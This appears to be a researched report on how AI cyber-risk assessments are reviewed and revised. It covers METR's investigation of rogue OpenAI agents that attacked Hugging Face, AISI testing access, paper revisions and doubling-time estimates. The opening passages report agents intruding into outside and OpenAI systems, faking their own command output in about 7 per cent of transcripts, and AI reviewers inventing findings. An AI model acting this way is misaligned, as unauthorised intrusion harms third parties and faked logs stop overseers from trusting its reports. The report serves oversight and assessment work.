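The investigators at first had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way could easily miss agents that had only helped to plan. After the investigators noted that their data were incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board, including some from the first set. To test whether this was enough, they took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each to its author's transcript. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, but that these covered only a little over 90 per cent of the activity itself because many had gaps.

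The reviewers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents missed a large amount of data for one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which could make its behaviour look more innocent than it was. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had also been running GPT-5.6 Sol. METR saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis but could not rule it out.

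The transcripts weren't fully trustworthy either. In about 7 per cent of them, agents had faked some of the recorded output of their own commands. The fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests. If 7 per cent of transcripts contain a fake, a reviewer who reads ten at random has only about a 52 per cent chance (1 − 0.93¹⁰) of picking at least one that does.

METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation could cover and could remove any non-public information from the report. The private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed thirty direct quotations in the public one. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also admitted worrying that such a report might discourage companies from inviting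 outside reviewers, and said this had influenced some drafting and editing decisions, but it stood by its findings.

The agreed scope limits the report more than the removals do. The two sides settled on seven questions, mostly about what the agents had done and why. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its planned fixes, the agents' earlier use of message boards in training, or their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The report is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved over roughly one week, but it contains hardly any about whether OpenAI has since fixed the problem.

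OpenAI published its own findings the same day, but Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company still had not disclosed everything. OpenAI's report drew partly on METR's investigation, so agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR described what a thorough investigation would need. According to The Decoder, METR said investigators should be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, METR had most of the transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. But OpenAI had deactivated the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, so the investigators couldn't test whether it would do the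 same thing again. Keeping such a model available for study would itself be risky, and searching training data would expose some of a company's most valuable secrets.

### Details that are too dangerous to publish

Some evidence would help attackers as much as reviewers. Fang and colleagues withheld their prompts for this reason, and Anthropic withheld most of the flaws that Mythos Preview found. One remedy is to show the details to a few vetted reviewers, who then publish a verdict. The public has to trust these reviewers, and each extra one adds to the risk of a leak. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 3 per cent with three reviewers and 18 per cent with twenty.

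Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of an undisclosed flaw, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, takes little effort, but outside reviewers can't judge whether the flaw was serious until the developer releases the details.

Reviewers should ask why each omission was made, because material can be left out for reasons other than danger. METR said that several things were removed from its report because of OpenAI's intellectual property.

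### Who decides what reviewers can test

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. Anthropic did not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before releasing it on 1 September 2026, although comparable American organisations had access, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

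Three weeks later Anthropic and OpenAI launched several more models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. AISI had been able to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, so AISI's access varied even between models from one company.

The interruption was short. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the US government had reversed its request. The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would again test models before release, and Infosecurity Magazine reported that AISI had resumed work on models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan was cautious about how long this would last, saying in NDTV Profit's *UK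 To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Gaps in access can bias the evidence as well as delay it. If companies or governments withhold the most capable models, the published results will make AI look less dangerous than it is. Testers who hope to be invited back also have a reason to soften their criticism.

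A law could require developers to give testers access, but Britain has no such law. A policy specialist at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, observed in ITPro's article *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that Narayan's announcement contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers. Such a law would help testers get access from a reluctant company that wants British customers. It would help much less if the US government forbade the company to share a model, and some companies might keep their best models out of Britain to avoid the requirement.

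A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of depending on commercial contracts. It responds to the US decision in June 2026 to require licences for foreigners to use Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone until the US lifted the controls on 1 July. An agreement with Washington would address the cause of September's interruption more directly than a British law. But Britain would probably have to offer something in return, and a later US government could still withdraw from the agreement.

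RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* calls for shared standards on who gets access, how and when, because AI companies now decide this case by case. Standards would make refusals of access easier to notice and harder to justify. But they would take time to negotiate, and companies might offer no more than the agreed minimum.

### Finishing a review before the next model appears

*Chasing Shadows* covered papers from 2023 and 2024 but appeared in December 2025, when developers had already replaced most of the models in those papers. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow almost sixfold during a year-long review. AISI works much faster than that, but it announced the Zero Energy results about three months after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, and in three months the task length would grow by about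 55 per cent.

Reviewers can save time by checking the test before the model arrives. They can examine the scoring, the comparisons and the rules for excluding runs while the testers are still building the range, leaving only the results to check afterwards. AISI also plans to run other companies' models on Zero Energy, so the five months spent building it will yield more results. However, the more people see a test in advance, the more likely its details are to end up in somebody's training data. Fixed rules may also suit the next model poorly.

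METR favours a narrow investigation to establish the basic facts, followed by a deeper one. Its report on the Hugging Face breach came out about six weeks after the attack ended, which is fast for work on this scale. But early versions can be misleading, and METR substantially expanded and revised its account after each return to OpenAI. Having AI do more of the reading would save more time but would also produce more of the errors that METR had to catch.

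Developers could instead wait for the review before releasing a model. If the model is dangerous, finding a scoring error or a weak safeguard may be worth a month's delay. But defenders would also get the model a month later, and a developer whose competitors don't wait will be under pressure to shorten the review.

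## How an assessment is revised

An assessment may need changing because somebody has found a mistake in it, or because the world has changed since it was written. Readers who see only the new number can't tell which happened. If an estimate of harm drops from $158 million to $119 million, attacks may have become less dangerous, or the authors may have fixed an error while the danger stayed the same.

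### Five responses to criticism or new evidence

| Response | When it fits | What should change downstream |
|---|---|---|
| Correct an error | A figure or statement was wrong on the day it came out | People who used it recalculate, and look again at decisions they based on it |
| Narrow a claim | The evidence is sound but covers less than the authors claimed | The figure stays, but people stop applying it outside the conditions tested |
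| Change an estimate | New evidence has arrived, and the old estimate was reasonable at the time | New decisions use the new figure, and old calculations keep their date |
| Replace a scenario | The attacker, target or type of attack no longer matches the risk that matters | Analysts need a new baseline, new attack steps and usually new tests |
| Withdraw the work | The main conclusion has lost its support | People who relied on it check whether their own conclusions stand without it |

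A correction doesn't always affect the conclusion. Anthropic corrected the reported speed of the AI's requests in the GTG-1002 campaign but did not change its estimate of the AI's share of the work. The correction to CVE-Bench, however, was large enough to change how two models compare.

AISI narrowed its claim about Zero Energy before publishing the result. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs still counted, but because of a mistake in the router's settings, they were little evidence of whether the model could break in from outside.

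After testers replace a scenario or a test, they can't directly compare new results with older ones. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the Zero Energy test showed the two Astra models to be far more capable than Claude Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. They probably are, but Mythos Preview wasn't among the three models in AISI's published results for that test. The claim compares Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts on an easier network with 12 in 12 on Zero Energy. Testers can make old and new results comparable by running some older models on the new test, as AISI did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

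However an assessment is revised, readers need a dated version, the reason for the change, the old and new values, and the effect on the conclusion. The old version should also stay available, because people will have made decisions based on it.

### A lower estimate followed by a higher one

In the invented estimate of harm from cybercrime, AI raised the expected annual harm from $50 million to $158.4 million, or 3.17 times the baseline. Suppose a developer has promised to strengthen its safeguards if the expected harm exceeds three times the baseline.

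A reviewer then points out that the 8 per cent success rate with AI came from tests without defenders. The baseline rate of 5 per cent came from real attacks, which did face defenders, so only the rate with AI needs correcting. The correction lowers it to 6 per cent. Three months later a newer model comes out, and attackers who use it make 30 attempts a year instead of 15.

| Version | What changed | Reason | Expected harm | Multiple of baseline | Effect on the conclusion |
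|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (January) | – | First estimate | $158.4 million | 3.17 | Above the developer's limit |
| 2 (March) | Success with AI: 8% to 6% | Tests had no defenders | $118.8 million | 2.38 | Below the limit |
| 3 (June) | Attempts per attacker: 15 to 30 | Newer model | $237.6 million | 4.75 | Above the limit |

The reviewer's correction still holds in June, although someone who saw only the first and last versions might think it was wrong because the estimated risk rose. Without the correction, the harm estimate in version 3 would have been $316.8 million, or 6.34 times the baseline. The correction lowers the estimate by a quarter in both March and June, and the new model doubles the estimate with or without it.

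Treating version 2 as good news would be the opposite mistake, because nothing about the criminals or their victims changed between January and March. A developer that added safeguards in January could reasonably argue in March that its own rule no longer required them. If it removed them, it would need them again three months later.

Version 3 also assumes a 6 per cent success rate for all 30 attempts. A careful reviewer would question this, because attackers may choose the easiest victims first. If the 15 extra attempts succeed only 4 per cent of the time, the average falls to 5 per cent and the total to $198 million, or 3.96 times the baseline. Version 3 should state whether the 6 per cent rate was kept because the new model had been tested or because there was no newer figure.

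### What changed in Google DeepMind's paper

Rodriguez and colleagues published several versions of their framework for estimating attack costs. The first and third versions, both from 2025, describe the same project but differ on four points that matter to anyone using its results.

| | Version 1 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The 12,000 cases | Attempts to use AI in cyberattacks | "AI involvement in cyber incidents" in the abstract, attempts in the main text |
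| The 50 tests | New challenges | Unpublished challenges from an outside company's library |
| Tasks solved | 12: both trivial ones, 6 easy, 4 medium, no hard ones | 11: both trivial ones, 4 easy, 4 medium, 1 hard |
| Conclusion about the model | Can't carry out complete attacks or help significantly with high-impact ones | Can't give attackers breakthrough abilities |

Revising a paper can make it less accurate, as happened when the description of the 12,000 cases changed. Rodriguez and colleagues' examples include looking up a published flaw, writing fake company profiles and brainstorming a publicity campaign. People who ask an AI for such things may never attack anyone. The main text of version 3 describes the cases correctly, but a reader who saw only the abstract could easily think that AI had played a part in 12,000 actual incidents. An analyst who used that number in a risk model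 as a count of attacks would be badly wrong.

Version 3 describes the tests more clearly. It names the supplier, Pattern Labs, and explains that the challenges weren't public. A reader of version 1 might have assumed that DeepMind built each test to match a bottleneck it had found. Tests chosen from an existing library match the bottlenecks less closely, but the people who wrote them weren't trying to support the framework.

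The new count of solved tasks appears to correct an error. Version 1 already listed the tasks the model had solved, apart from the trivial ones: four easy, four medium and one hard. With the two trivial ones, that makes 11. Rodriguez and colleagues also wrote in version 1 that the model could solve half of the easy tasks, which fits four out of eight, not six. The total fell by only one, but the number of hard tasks solved rose from none to one. An analyst who had cited "0 of 12" as a sign that hard tasks were out of reach would need to revise that claim slightly, since the model succeeded in only 10 per cent of its runs on the hard task it solved.

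The most important change is to the conclusion. In version 1, Rodriguez and colleagues judged the model "incapable of either carrying out end-to-end attacks" or significantly assisting with high-impact ones. Fifty separate exercises can't establish that, because a model that fails most of them might still save an expert a lot of time. The narrower conclusion in version 3 allows for this possibility and fits their view that AI could mainly increase the speed and scale of attacks. A defender who had used version 1 to justify ignoring AI-assisted attackers would have to reconsider, although the test scores had hardly changed.

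Comparing the texts shows what changed but not why. Peer reviewers or colleagues might have asked for the changes, or the authors might have noticed the problems themselves. With a short list of changes and the reasons for them, readers would not have had to guess or compare the versions line by line.

### AISI's estimates of the doubling time

New models led AISI to change its estimate of how fast AI is improving at cyber tasks. There is no sign that the earlier figure was a mistake. According to CyberScoop, the estimate concerns the 80 per cent time horizon.

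| Date | AISI's view | Growth in task length over a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Doubling every 8 months | 2.8 times |
| February 2026 | Doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024 | 5.9 times |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 well above both trends | No new rate |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives this history and adds that the two newest models may or may not mark the start of a faster trend. This caution was sensible, because two models released within weeks of each other can show that a trend line was too low but not how steep the next one will be. According to Help Net Security, AISI also said its evidence left open how the rate of progress will change, when AI will reach particular capability thresholds, and how it will perform against companies that defend themselves.

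Changing the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 affects other calculations, such as the gap in the length of tasks that closed and open-weight models can handle. With the 4.7-month figure, closed models could handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open-weight models could. The November estimate of 8 months would have understated the gap, at only 1.4 to 1.8 times.

AISI made the February estimate internally, but other versions of it had begun to spread before the May post. Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks* quotes British ministers warning companies on 15 April 2026 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling roughly every four months. CyberScoop later gave the February estimate as about five months. Doubling every four months means eightfold growth in a year, while doubling every five months means about 5.3-fold growth. The ministers may have rounded 4.7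 months down, or they may have had a newer figure that included Mythos Preview. Their version also left out that AISI had measured task length, at a set level of reliability, on what it calls a narrow set of tests.

The ministers told company boards to take responsibility for cybersecurity, fix basic weaknesses such as old software and missing backups, and sign up for official warnings. A company should do all of that whether AI's abilities double in four months or eight. The doubling time matters much more to somebody who needs a date, such as a developer deciding how soon its safeguards must be ready.

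A separate study gives AISI's figure some support. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm Lyptus Research, working with ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Both figures come from the same study and differ only because of the starting year, so a doubling time is hard to use or revise without a starting date. Lyptus also used a 50% success threshold rather than AISI's 80%, so the difference between AISI's 4.7 months and Lyptus's 5.7 is not evidence of a slowdown.

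### GPT-5.5's extra success

A smaller change in AISI's results is harder to interpret. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones, the 32-step company network, in 2 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security reported that the figure had risen to 3 of 10 by May, but it isn't clear why.

If AISI got 3 of 10 by rescoring one run that it had wrongly counted as a failure, the new figure corrects an error and replaces the old one. If the 3 of 10 came from running the model ten more times, both results are valid, and the best estimate combines them into 5 successes in 20, or 25 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval about 9 to 49 per cent). If the second set of runs had a bigger budget or better tools, the two figures describe different conditions, and an analyst should keep them separate.

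A difference of one success in ten could easily be due to chance, so it would not justify changing a threat model. But the same uncertainty about a larger change could have serious consequences. The rise for Claude Mythos Preview, from 3 of 10 to 6 of 10, is easier to use because AISI identified the second model as a newer version. Each result applies to its own version of the model, so the April figure needs no correction.

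### The withdrawn paper on AI and ransomware

In April 2025, a research group at the MIT Sloan School of Management and Safe Security, a company that sells tools for managing cyber risk, released a working paper called *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*. They analysed more than 2,800 ransomware incidents and concluded that attackers who used AI carried out about 80 per cent of them. MIT Sloan publicised the figure that autumn.

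The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the paper offered no evidence for its claim that almost every major ransomware group was using AI. He also pointed out that one of its examples was Emotet, malware that had been inactive for some time. Other specialists who dealt with ransomware attacks had not seen AI used in anywhere near 80 per cent of them.

MIT took the paper down and posted a notice that the authors were updating it in response to recent reviews. Michael Siegel, a co-author, told The Register that a new version was coming. He said the paper's message was that attackers were using AI more, that somebody should find a way to measure this, and that companies could prepare.

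Withdrawal was the right response. Changing 80 per cent to another number would have required evidence about which attacks had involved AI, and the critics' complaint was that the paper had none. Siegel's summary is much more modest and may well be true, but it needs its own evidence. The withdrawal leaves the question of how often ransomware groups used AI where it was before the paper came out, and doesn't show that they rarely did.

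The figure would have been easy to misuse even with evidence to support it. Suppose ten groups each carried out 100 attacks, and eight of the groups each used AI in one attack, to translate a ransom note. Then 80 per cent of attacks would come from groups that use AI, but only 8 of the 1,000 attacks would have involved it. Those groups would probably have carried out the eight attacks anyway, so the uplift could be close to zero.

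Anyone who used the 80 per cent figure in a threat model should remove it and check which conclusions depended on it. An analyst who cited it as evidence that ransomware groups adopt AI quickly could look for other evidence, such as Anthropic's records of banned accounts. But one who multiplied total ransomware losses by 0.8 to estimate the harm due to AI would have to drop the result.

Taking the original off the website made it harder for people who had cited the paper to check what it had claimed. Leaving the paper up with a clear notice on every page would have been better.

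### When an assessment expires

Some assessments become unreliable with age even though they contain no mistakes. On 1 December 2026, the day of the Zero Energy results, Haigh, on behalf of the NCSC, advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as likely out of date and to review it, according to Help Net Security.

That covers some of the NCSC's own work. In May 2025 the agency forecast that AI would make attacks more frequent, more effective and harder to detect by 2027, according to *AI set to supercharge cyber threats by 2027* in Data Centre & Network News. The Zero Energy result does not contradict that forecast. A review might find that the general direction was right and only the examples, the speed and the advice on timing need to change. The NCSC had since published a newer assessment, in November 2026.

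Haigh's advice to defenders shows what such a review might change. He told organisations to fix software flaws within hours, not days, to remove internet access from systems that don't need it, and to disconnect old systems that they can't update or monitor. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he admitted that only the urgency was new. For the engineering firm, a 2025 analysis may list all the right defences but be wrong about how quickly they have to work. "Most software up to date" might have meant updates within two weeks, which now gives attackers plenty of time to use AI to exploit a published flaw.

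A cut-off at the end of 2025 is crude, though easy to remember. An analysis from January 2026 passes it despite predating Mythos Preview, and at AISI's February rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would have grown about fivefold by December. The NCSC's November assessment was four weeks old when the Zero Energy results came out. Analysts should therefore also decide which events should prompt an early review.

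| Event | What to review first |
|---|---|
| A model completes a step that the assessment treated as beyond AI | The chance of success, and which step is the bottleneck |
| An open-weight model matches a restricted one | Access to AI, and the number of attackers |
| Testers publish results against active defenders | The allowance for detection |
| Investigators find attackers using AI at a new stage of real attacks | The attack steps, and the number of attempts |
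| The target moves to cloud services or starts monitoring at night | The defences, and perhaps the whole scenario |
| Somebody corrects or withdraws a source | Every figure that came from it |

Mathur quoted AISI on several barriers between the Zero Energy result and a real attack: the provider's safeguards and monitoring, the need to gain initial access, and security teams that detect intruders and respond. Good evidence that attackers with AI can get past one of these would be a reason to review an assessment at once rather than on its next scheduled date.

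Analysts can plan for some of these events. According to Help Net Security, Haigh expects open models with abilities like GPT-6 Astra's to appear during 2027, because open models trail closed ones by four to six months. Astra was released in September 2026, so they could appear as early as January to March 2027. The next version of Zero Energy will also test whether models can break in from outside, which many threat models assume they can. AISI expects to test models from other developers too, so a threat model that assumes only OpenAI has such a model may soon be out of date.

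Developers release models so often that reviewing everything after each release would leave no time for other work. Analysts can avoid this by working out in advance how much a figure would have to change to alter a decision. In version 2 of the invented estimate, AI multiplied harm by 2.38, and the developer's limit was 3. If nothing else changed, the estimate would reach the limit when attackers made about 19 attempts a year instead of 15, or when their success rate rose from 6 per cent to about 7.6 per cent. If the March version had included those two thresholds, analysts would have known to review it as soon as attackers passed 19 attempts a year, without waiting for them to reach 30.
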